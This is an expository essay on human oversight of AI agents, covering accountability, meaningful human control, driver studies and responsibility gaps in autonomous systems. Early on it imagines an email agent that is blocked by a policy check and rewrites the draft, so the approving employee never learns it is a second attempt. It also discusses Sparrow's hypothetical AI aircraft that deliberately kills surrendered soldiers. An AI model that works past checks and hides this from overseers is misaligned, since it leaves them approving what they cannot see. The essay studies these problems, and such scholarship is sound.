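# Human oversight of AI agents and the records needed to assign responsibility

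## AI agents, overseers and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a system built on a model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as calling software tools, sending messages or changing files. Human oversight means that a person is assigned to approve, monitor, stop or review those actions. When an agent does harm, finding out who was in control and who must answer for it depends largely on the record, meaning the surviving evidence of the run and its oversight, such as logs, approvals, settings and messages. Moral philosophers, lawyers, scholars of public administration and security engineers have all worked on these questions, but they use "responsible" in different senses.

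An agent that handles a firm's correspondence reads customer records, drafts an email and shows the draft to an employee. She clicks "approve" and the agent sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It argues that most deployed agent systems leave too little evidence to answer these questions with confidence. The support for that claim is indirect, because the scan of public agent code it cites counted security flaws, not missing records, but the case shows how easily the problem arises. In a fuller version, the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the text before the employee approves it. If she sees only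 the rewritten draft, she has no way of knowing that she is approving a second attempt.

### Who can see and change what

At least five roles are involved in that one email. The model developer trained the underlying model. The harness maker wrote the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes the log. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use under its own authority. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the overseer is the person assigned to approve the agent's actions or watch it. Here the firm is both deployer and principal, and the employee is the overseer. In other cases the roles are divided differently. When an accountancy practice uses an agent to write to the tax office for a client, the practice is the deployer and the client is the principal. A programmer who runs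 a coding agent on her own laptop may be deployer, principal and overseer at once.

| Party | Normally sees | Can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and the requests that reach its servers if it hosts the model | The model's training and built-in refusals |
| Harness maker | The code, and logs from customers who share them | Which actions pause for approval, what the approval screen displays, what the log keeps |
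| Deployer | Its own settings and databases, and the logs it receives from the harness | Which data and tools the agent can reach, who oversees it and with how much time |
| Principal | The request and the result | The instruction, and whether to use an agent at all |
| Overseer | The approval screen, here a recipient and a draft | Whether this email goes out, and sometimes its wording |

Contracts and settings can alter any of these rows, but the employee's usually has the least in it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note that a supervisor may see only the final output even when the event that mattered came earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask, and that another company may hold the logs. They argue that effective oversight requires the causal power to intervene, enough access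 to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. These conditions come from expert judgement rather than measurement, but the employee falls short of them. She can stop one email but cannot see which customer records the agent read, and she may have no instructions for a draft that merely looks odd.

The distance grows when an agent hands part of the job to another agent, or calls a tool that calls a further service. A delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents, tools and services through which an instruction becomes an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records which agent called an outside service but not which agent gave that agent the task.

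### Control, oversight and accountability

Control is power over conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, includes orders, directives, financial incentives and laws among the means of control. For an AI agent, these means also include access permissions, spending limits and a stop button. Oversight is an activity that a person can carry out with very little control. For example, an employee overseeing an agent may be able to refuse one of its emails but not block its access to the customer database. The administrator who granted that access had far more control over what could leak, but may never have looked at any of the agent's runs.

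Bovens, who wrote about the institutions of the European Union, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the party the actor works for. It also need not impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose problems and make recommendations, and they rely on parliament to apply pressure. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition, but Bovens requires that they be possible, because otherwise he sees no difference between being held to account and handing over information with nothing at stake.

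On this definition, a firm that publishes its agent's logs is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine them and the firm does not have to justify anything. The agent cannot be accountable in the firm's place, even if it can generate text that explains the email, because the actor in Bovens's scheme is a person or an organisation with an obligation to explain.

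Auditability is a property of the system. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, check that against policy and assign responsibility. They define accountability as the auditor's ability to reach those verdicts, and conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The conclusion follows almost automatically from their definition. It is false in Bovens's sense of accountability, because a regulator can summon a firm that kept no logs, and the missing logs may be the first thing the firm has to explain. The regulator would, however, lack the means to check the explanation. The two accounts are compatible because auditability supplies a forum with evidence, while an obligation to appear before the forum has to come from law, contract or custom.

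Bovens also describes two difficulties that also apply to AI agents. An actor often faces "many eyes", several forums that want different information and apply different standards. After the email, a data-protection authority may want to know about access rules, the affected customers about their losses, and the employee's manager about how closely she was paying attention that afternoon. A forum faces "many hands", because an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. It can hold the organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or every member, or each individual in proportion to their part. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most evidence, which may partly explain why legal forums so often hold the organisation responsible instead.

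### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" has several senses, so judging each person's part requires some care with the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a captain who loses his ship. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) retells it, the story uses "responsible" to refer to the cause of the sinking and to the captain's incompetence, duties and liability. Vincent (2011) separates six concepts of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*. Five senses matter most for the email, and they do not all apply to the same people.

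Causal responsibility for a harm means having helped bring it about. The agent's tool call, the employee's click, the administrator's permission and the design of the approval screen all did so. We can know what caused a harm and still know little about who was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. According to Vincent, a harm also has too many causes for causation alone to single anyone out, so we need to look at people's duties to pick one cause among them.

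Those duties are role responsibility. If the firm has told the employee to check every outgoing message for personal data, she has that responsibility even on days when nothing goes wrong and for emails she had no part in drafting. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, points out that neglecting a role can make a person responsible in the other senses too. Whether she is responsible in those senses therefore depends largely on what her role was. An employee told to click approve so the queue keeps moving has a different duty from one told to read each draft against the customer file, even if both use the same button.

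Answerability is being open to a justified demand for an explanation, whether or not one is at fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines that you come home to find your parked car damaged and a driver tells you that he hit it. You should not blame him yet, since he may have swerved to avoid a child, but you can fairly expect him to explain, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The employee can likewise be expected to explain her approval. She might offer a justification, such as that the recipient needed the data at once to stop a fraud, or an excuse, such as that the screen displayed only the first lines of the draft. In both cases she admits that she gave the approval. If she says that a colleague was using her account, she denies responsibility, and a log that identifies only the account cannot be used to refute her.

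Duff observes that we must answer morally even for harm we cause by accident. Criminal law usually requires the prosecution to prove both the act and a guilty mind before anyone has to answer, but some statutes require less. Under the British Food Safety Act 1990, as Duff describes it, the prosecution need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. She then avoids conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions, which will be hard if she kept no records. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a missing log would weaken the deployer's defence. If the injured customer had to prove carelessness instead, the missing log would make that harder.

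To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame because of what one knew, intended or neglected. Liability, in the sense lawyers generally need, is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, with or without fault. (Duff uses the word more widely, to include liability to blame.) Either can exist without the other. Duff cites an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled water, of which a person could be guilty without any means of knowing that it was happening. He thinks such convictions unjust, but they still impose liability. An employee may also have been plainly careless while the law makes her employer pay for the harm. So the firm can be liable and the employee answerable without either being blameworthy, while a manager who knew that the checks were a sham can deserve blame even though he never handled the email.

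### Control and knowledge

Blame depends more on a person's state of mind than the other senses of responsibility do. Philosophers usually hold that someone deserves praise or blame for an action if, and only if, she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a man who presses a wall button, starting a treadmill that a woman is standing on; she falls and breaks an arm. Whether he is to blame seems to depend on his awareness of four things.

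Clicking "approve" is much like pressing that button. The employee has to be aware that her click sends this text to this person and does not just save a draft. She also has to be aware of what makes this wrong, which is that the text contains data the recipient should not have. Philosophers dispute whether she must also think of it as wrong. She has to foresee the consequence, though they disagree on whether she must foresee this particular harm or only that someone might be harmed. Some add that she must believe she had an alternative, and she may not believe that if her manager has told her to clear the queue by noon. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues instead that a person can be blameworthy even if she thinks she could not have done otherwise.

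Ignorance is not always an excuse. If the disclosure was in an attachment that the employee never opened, most philosophers would ask whether she is to blame for not opening it. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that this question leads to a regress. On their view, skipping the attachment is itself an act, and she is to blame for it only if she was aware at the time of what she was risking. If she was not, we have to look for a still earlier failing. Applied strictly, the argument excuses many careless people. It assumes that awareness must be conscious at the moment of action. If so, an employee who has approved two hundred harmless drafts and clicks without thinking has, at least at first sight, an excuse. Opponents reply that anyone could then escape blame by taking care not to think. They add that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy seems blameworthy, even though it was not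 on her mind when she fed the child. This reply seems right for an employee who had time to read. It is less convincing if her firm allows her eight seconds a draft, and in that case it is more promising to ask what the person who set that pace knew.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version of the control condition, which they call guidance control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires that the action come from the person's own decision-making mechanism and that this mechanism be moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism need not respond to every good reason, but it must respond in an understandable pattern, including to moral reasons. The person need not have been able to act otherwise. An employee who would have stopped on noticing a stranger's account number meets the test, but it is much less clear that an employee who would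 have clicked whatever the screen displayed does. Philosophers of technology later adapted the idea to machines by requiring that a system's behaviour track the relevant human reasons. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. Whether AI produces such gaps is disputed.

Suppose the only surviving record of the email's approval is a log entry with a time, the employee's account name and the word "approved". This is a confirmation, a logged click that indicates assent. If nobody has altered the entry, it may be enough to check whether the email complied with a rule requiring approval before sending. It cannot settle whether the employee is to blame, because it doesn't show what was on her screen or how long she had to read it. If the law makes the firm pay regardless of fault, her state of mind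 may not matter to the claim. Whether a record is sufficient therefore depends on the question being asked.

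## What makes human control meaningful

The employee who approved the email was a "human in the loop", because the agent could send nothing until she clicked. That gave her some power over the agent, but hardly control over what it disclosed. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate among campaigners and diplomats, who had already met this difficulty with weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets by themselves. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on such weapons, although nobody had settled what it meant. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports that Horowitz and Scharre criticised its continued use in 2015 because it had no agreed meaning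 and no clear route to application. The talks have yet to produce a treaty. On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026).

Having a human in the loop is not enough to make control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give several reasons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. She may lack information or options, as in Horowitz and Scharre's example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. She may also act deliberately but misjudge what the machine can do. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds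 that operators have little time to decide and that the way a system presents information can bias them. Forming a complete picture of the situation would take them a long time, and the point of using AI is to save that time. Telling operators to look more carefully therefore tends to cancel the benefit of the machine.

Scholars of autonomous weapons also disagreed about how close to an attack the human decision must be. Some, including Peter Asaro, held that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, and so deploy a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubted that existing procedures would ensure it. Their own account, the starting point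 for most later work, sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control adapts guidance control, the theory that people are responsible for actions that come from their own decision-making mechanism when that mechanism responds to reasons. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their tracking condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effect.

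To explain "responsive", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, you know something only if your belief would change with the facts. You must believe a truth, but it must also be the case that you would not believe it if it were false, and that you would believe it if it were true. A system tracks a reason in a similar way. Let R be the fact that a draft email contains data the recipient should not have, and let B be the agent's holding the draft back. Then tracking requires two things:

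- if R were the case, the agent would do B;
- if R were not the case, the agent would not do B.

An agent that holds back every draft meets the first requirement but not the second. Both requirements are counterfactual, meaning they concern situations that may never have arisen.

A system can therefore produce the right result every time and still fail to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An email filter that stops every draft containing the word "confidential" could look just as reliable until someone pastes a customer's bank details into a draft without that word.

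In the weapons case, the system has to track both facts and reasons. It must detect relevant facts, such as whether there are children at the target, and its behaviour must change with the commander's reasons in light of those facts. Good sensors are of little use if the weapon fires whatever they detect. The account allows for probabilistic systems, so it requires reasonable reliability in both respects rather than perfection. The threshold depends on the setting. For example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

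"System" here includes people and their surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it runs in a separate lane. Similarly, a firm might do more for tracking by removing the agent's access to customer files than by improving the filter on its drafts.

### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her, or react to her morally in other ways, because of those effects and her role. Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink when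 he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two different times to many people and the machines between them.

It matters that the same person meets both parts. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Together, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, and nobody intends misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no individual has both kinds of understanding.

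The first kind is demanding. They quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A manager who deploys an email agent faces lower-stakes versions of the same questions. Official procedures may require her to answer them without ensuring that she can.

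Designers bear some of the responsibility. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, because he may later be locked into a system that doesn't. If he could have checked and didn't, he can be responsible for a resulting collision. But he also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so the responsibility may be theirs instead. On this view, designers have a duty to make the user's check possible. A designer would breach that duty by giving an employee an approval screen with no way to find out what it leaves out, whatever her job description says.

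### Whose reasons count

Tracking does not specify which reasons, or whose, a system should follow. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio made this more precise by sorting reasons by their distance from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction with a self-driving car. Proximal reasons are immediate and specific, such as the reason to slow down now or to yield to this pedestrian. Distal reasons are more remote and general, and include plans, values and institutional norms. A car can brake, merge and yield correctly for the whole trip and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

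Calvert describes a similar scale, on which distal reasons bear on why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons on how it carries the strategy out. The driver's reasons lie near the proximal end and society's values near the distal end. Agents that act over long periods make this difference matter more. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each reply might be just what she would have written, while a month of replies to one journalist gives away the content of an unpublished paper. Checking the replies singly would reveal nothing wrong. (Whether limits set in advance can do better is a separate question.)

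The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act, and a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of acting. An employee who wants to embarrass a rival has a motivating reason to forward the rival's file, but probably no normative reason. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition has to concern normative reasons. This seems right if the condition is meant to secure morally acceptable control, since adapting to the employee's spite would not make an agent's behaviour more acceptable.

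Veluwenkamp also raises a problem with the normative reading. Normative reasons may belong to no one in particular. If a draft exposes a customer's bank details, that is a reason not to send it, whoever is in charge. An agent that responds to this reason behaves better, but it is not obvious why that should put the agent under a particular person's control or make that person responsible for it. The agent would respond the same way if nobody were supervising it.

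One reply is that many normative reasons come with a role. A data-protection officer has a reason to check outgoing messages that a colleague lacks, and that reason passes to whoever next holds the post. Baum and colleagues likewise count commitments typical of a role among distal reasons. An agent that responds to what the officer's role requires therefore tracks reasons that belong to an identifiable person, even if that person is lazy. This reply is convincing only where the relevant role has been assigned. If the firm never decided who was to guard customer data, there is still a reason not to leak it, but responding to that reason does not connect the agent to any particular person.

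Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a harder case, in which a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's actual reasons, even though they are bad, and they accept that meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. On the normative reading, the weapon seems to fail tracking, since the civilians' lives make no difference to what it does. Yet the commander is plainly responsible, just as someone who releases a tiger into a crowd is responsible without controlling the tiger. Accepting this reading means that a person can be fully responsible for what a system does without having meaningful control of it, so an investigator who finds that control was missing has not shown that nobody is to blame.

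### Turning the conditions into practice

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology tried to fill this gap by deriving four properties that a system under such control should have. They derived them through discussion across disciplines, from engineering to ethnography, so the properties are reasoned proposals, not experimental findings. The four properties might apply to the email as follows.

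| Property | In the email case |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate | The firm states which kinds of message the agent may send, and to whom |
| People and AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations | The employee and the agent both treat attachments as part of what needs checking |
| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | The employee does not bear responsibility for database permissions she could not change |
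| Explicit links connect the AI agent's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Each message leads back to someone who knew she might have to answer for it |

The first property extends the car industry's idea of an "operational design domain", the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated system is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but its acceptable use is driving nails. Similarly, an email agent can write to anyone whose address it finds, so someone has to decide whom it should write to.

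The third property addresses an omission in the original definition of tracing, which covers understanding the system and one's moral position but not the power to change anything. A safety engineer whose warnings are ignored by management could still meet that definition. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would not let her carry more responsibility than her authority allows.

Calvert and colleagues went further and gave tracing a score. As Calvert describes the method, it identifies the components of an automated driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and then evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. With any such score, much depends on how one combines the marks. Take some invented marks out of ten. A programmer gets 9 for understanding the car and 2 for seeing herself as responsible for it, while a driver gets 2 and 9.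 The average for each quality is 5.5, which looks tolerable, but this is the gap between programmers and commanders again. A better rule takes each person's lower mark and then the highest of those across all the people:

score = max over persons of min(understanding, moral awareness)

Here that gives 2, a sign that nobody is close to meeting the condition.

### What drivers report

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) also examined whether drivers notice any of this. They reanalysed 99 usable interviews from a set of 103 with users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, close to words about safety or trust, then judged whether the car in each passage had done what the driver wanted.

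Across accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane, drivers described feeling unsafe 37 times in total, and each time the car had failed to track their reasons. They described feeling safe 54 times, but the car had also failed to track their reasons in 13 of those cases. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time so that he or she could quickly override any sudden braking. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but proved to be faster ten seconds later. The analysis counts this as a tracking failure because the driver had not expected the manoeuvre. It may still have served his distal reasons, unlike braking that is correct but defeats the driver's plan.

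The interviews are weak evidence that tracking makes people feel safe. The researchers judged both tracking and feelings of safety from the same remarks, so a driver's complaint about a sudden stop was likely to count as evidence of both poor tracking and feeling unsafe. The drivers were also volunteers recruited through social media, and they were using early software. Still, the study shows that feeling safe is a poor test of control, since drivers often felt safe when the car was not doing what they wanted.

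A later experiment added measurements of behaviour. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and the drivers, who had no pedals, had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. On every automated trip, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without alerting the driver, who had to correct it. The researchers had warned the drivers that the automation could make such mistakes.

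Each driver made four trips in each of two modes. In shared control, driver and automation turned the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation gave up control completely once the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually took it back after the driver let go. After each trip, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, such as that they had enough control, that the vehicle had understood their intentions and that they had felt responsible. The researchers had matched these statements to the properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues.

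Drivers felt less understood by the vehicle the more their force on the wheel conflicted with the automation's. They commented that mismatched intentions, a lack of safety and resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted increased it. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary evidence for their method because the participants were few, young and drawn from one university community. The questions covered three of the four properties, leaving out the moral limits on where the car should operate. They also concerned only the driver, although tracing responsibility might lead to a manufacturer or a regulator. The link between force and feeling is still useful because a car can store steering forces, which an investigator could use to find disagreements that the driver has forgotten or does not want to mention.

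### Testing the account

A system could track the right reasons with nobody responsible for it, because the two conditions are separate. Suppose a contractor built the firm's email filter and has since left. The filter responds correctly to customer data, but nobody at the firm knows how it works or sees its behaviour as their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that such a system is not under meaningful human control, however well it responds to reasons. They compare it to a person acting under manipulation, whose conduct follows someone's reasons but not her own. The lack of a responsible person has no visible effect while the filter works, but it matters when the firm changes its database and someone needs to ask whether the filter will still work.

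Tracking also assumes that the relevant reasons favour one course of action, but Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that they may not. Suppose a draft email would warn its recipient of a fraud but reveal another customer's address. If neither sending nor waiting is better overall, an agent that sends and an agent that waits may be equally responsive to reasons, and we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the agent weighed them well or picked at random. Kozlovski also sees a difficulty for tracing. An overseer asked why the email went out can explain why sending it was acceptable, but she may have no reason to give for sending it rather than waiting.

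Kozlovski uses the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, to argue that tracing requires more than finding someone to name. Picking out the safety driver or a software engineer afterwards would not satisfy the condition. The responsible person must have had suitable training, and the system's design must have made it feasible for that person to act on their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

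But the account is inconsistent about what the person must actually understand or feel. The definition is satisfied if she is "in the position to understand", which would cover a manager who had the manual and never opened it. Elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs. George and colleagues cite earlier findings that people feel less like the one acting as automation increases, and that they are less ready to accept responsibility for something they feel they did not cause. If feeling responsible were necessary for control, a careless organisation could put its system beyond anyone's control by making its staff feel like bystanders. It seems better to use the stricter test when designing a system and the looser one when deciding afterwards who is answerable. The manager who never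 opened the manual would then still be answerable, although the firm should not have relied on her.

The two conditions require different evidence. An ordinary log of one run records one situation and one response, while tracking concerns what the agent would have done in other situations. To test tracking, an investigator needs the same version of the agent with the same settings, so that she can alter the draft and see whether the behaviour changes. If she can't run that test, she needs past cases varied enough to separate the relevant feature from other features that usually appear with it, as a photograph of a husky in snow would. Many agents can respond differently to the same input, so she needs more than one repetition and a standard for how often the response must be right. She also needs the policies and role assignments in force at the time to tell whose reasons the agent was supposed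 to follow.

Most of the useful evidence for tracing dates from before the harm and concerns a person's training, the test results she had seen, the faults she knew about and what she had authority to stop. An organisation chart supplies only a name. A signed statement accepting responsibility is some evidence that she knew others might blame her, but very little evidence that she understood the system. In the email case, the entry with the employee's account name and the word "approved" would not establish either of these things, and an investigator might learn more from the firm's training files than from anything the harness logged.

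## Whether AI leaves harms for which no one is responsible

Suppose the firm's staff-training files are in order. The employee knew what the email agent could do, the administrator had followed the rules on access, and the developer had tested for leaks, but the agent still disclosed a customer's data by a route that none of them had thought of. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap*, which introduced the term, that nobody is responsible in such cases because no person had enough control over what the machine did, and that these cases will become more common as people delegate more to machines. Others reply that the ordinary ideas of negligence and accident already cover them.

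### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with machines that do not learn. A manual tells the operator what a device will do in normal use, and an operator who relies on it takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. The manual can be implicit. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. Machines that learn while they work upset this division. His argument runs roughly as follows:

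1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules of behaviour during use, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully anticipate.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine can predict or control everything it does.
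4. So nobody has enough control over some of the harms these machines cause.
5. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those harms in the traditional way.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that moral practice and the law must find some way to deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting at considerable cost. The system adapts by trying out alternatives, so occasional bad choices are part of how it works, not a defect. Even if the manufacturer could prove that the system's average performance will approach the best possible, it could not have prevented this delay. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for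 selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, though it may be the main one for someone who has suffered a loss. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument. If a law made manufacturers pay regardless of fault, his fifth step would still apply to blame but would be much weaker as an argument about compensation.

The second premise fits today's agents only loosely. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent is working, and its behaviour varies mainly because each run brings new documents, messages and tool results. The third premise can still be true. Matthias says supervision also fails for other reasons, such as when the machine has information the operator lacks, when it works too fast, or when a human expert would cost too much. He remarks that nobody would need the machine if an expert could always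 check it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly hold that gaps can arise with systems that do not learn.

### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Those reasons do not justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

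Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the weapon learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He does not hold the commanding officer responsible either, because the officer's orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it. The weapon itself could be responsible only if it could be punished, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer in ways that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to be responsible themselves. Because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.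 Matthias, by contrast, expects society to keep its learning machines and deal with the responsibility gap.

Sparrow's conclusion depends on a strong sense of "autonomous". If the word means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable, he allows that using it may be like firing long-range artillery. A commander who orders the shelling accepts that some shells may go astray, and remains responsible when they do. An email agent that occasionally misreads an instruction seems much closer to the artillery than to the aircraft he imagines. His argument therefore gives little support to a firm that disclaims responsibility because its agent is unpredictable.

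Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armed forces to drop the requirement, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the communications link. Even while the requirement lasts, approval may not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear whether we can hold the pilot responsible. An employee who approves an email after reading only the agent's own summary of the attachment is in a similar position.

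Two replies to Sparrow rely on military institutions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for what such weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office could agree beforehand to take responsibility for the machine, as one of the duties of the office. Consent makes it less unfair to impose consequences on that person, but it does not make them guilty of a killing. How far the proposal succeeds depends on why someone must be responsible. Sparrow says we owe our enemies someone who accepts responsibility for their deaths, or who can be held responsible, and that their relatives are entitled to know the reasons. A willing officeholder could satisfy much of that, but not a demand that the wrongdoer be the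 one who suffers.

### Four gaps and the records they need

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. That gap concerns culpability, their term for blameworthiness. The other three are in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Because the four gaps have different causes, a log that helps with one can be useless for another.

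AI opens a *culpability gap* by giving people good excuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car that combines one company's automated system with another's software and a third's machine learning, uses data from many other drivers, and is subject to several public agencies. All these parties might contribute to an avoidable crash that none of them could reasonably have predicted. An office email agent might reveal a customer's illness by combining a calendar entry and an invoice that are each harmless alone. The developer, the employee and the administrator who gave the agent access to both may each have an excuse. Test reports, warnings and old complaints can expose a false excuse, for example by showing that the administrator had seen the same thing happen before. If all the excuses are true, even a perfect record will only confirm that no one is culpable. Bureaucracies produced such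 gaps long before AI, but opaque software makes it even less likely that anyone had the intention, foresight and control that culpability requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

*Moral accountability* is answerability in everyday dealings with other people. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give her patient any reasons for the diagnosis. A customer may ask the employee why the firm refused his refund, and she may have only the agent's draft to offer. A record of the documents the agent read and the rules the firm had given it would help her explain the decision. A list of tool calls alone would not, because it gives the order of the agent's actions without the reasons for them. An explanation the agent generates afterwards may be plausible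 but inaccurate. The obstacle is often commercial. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that developers keep their systems closed to prevent industrial espionage and tie customers to their support services.

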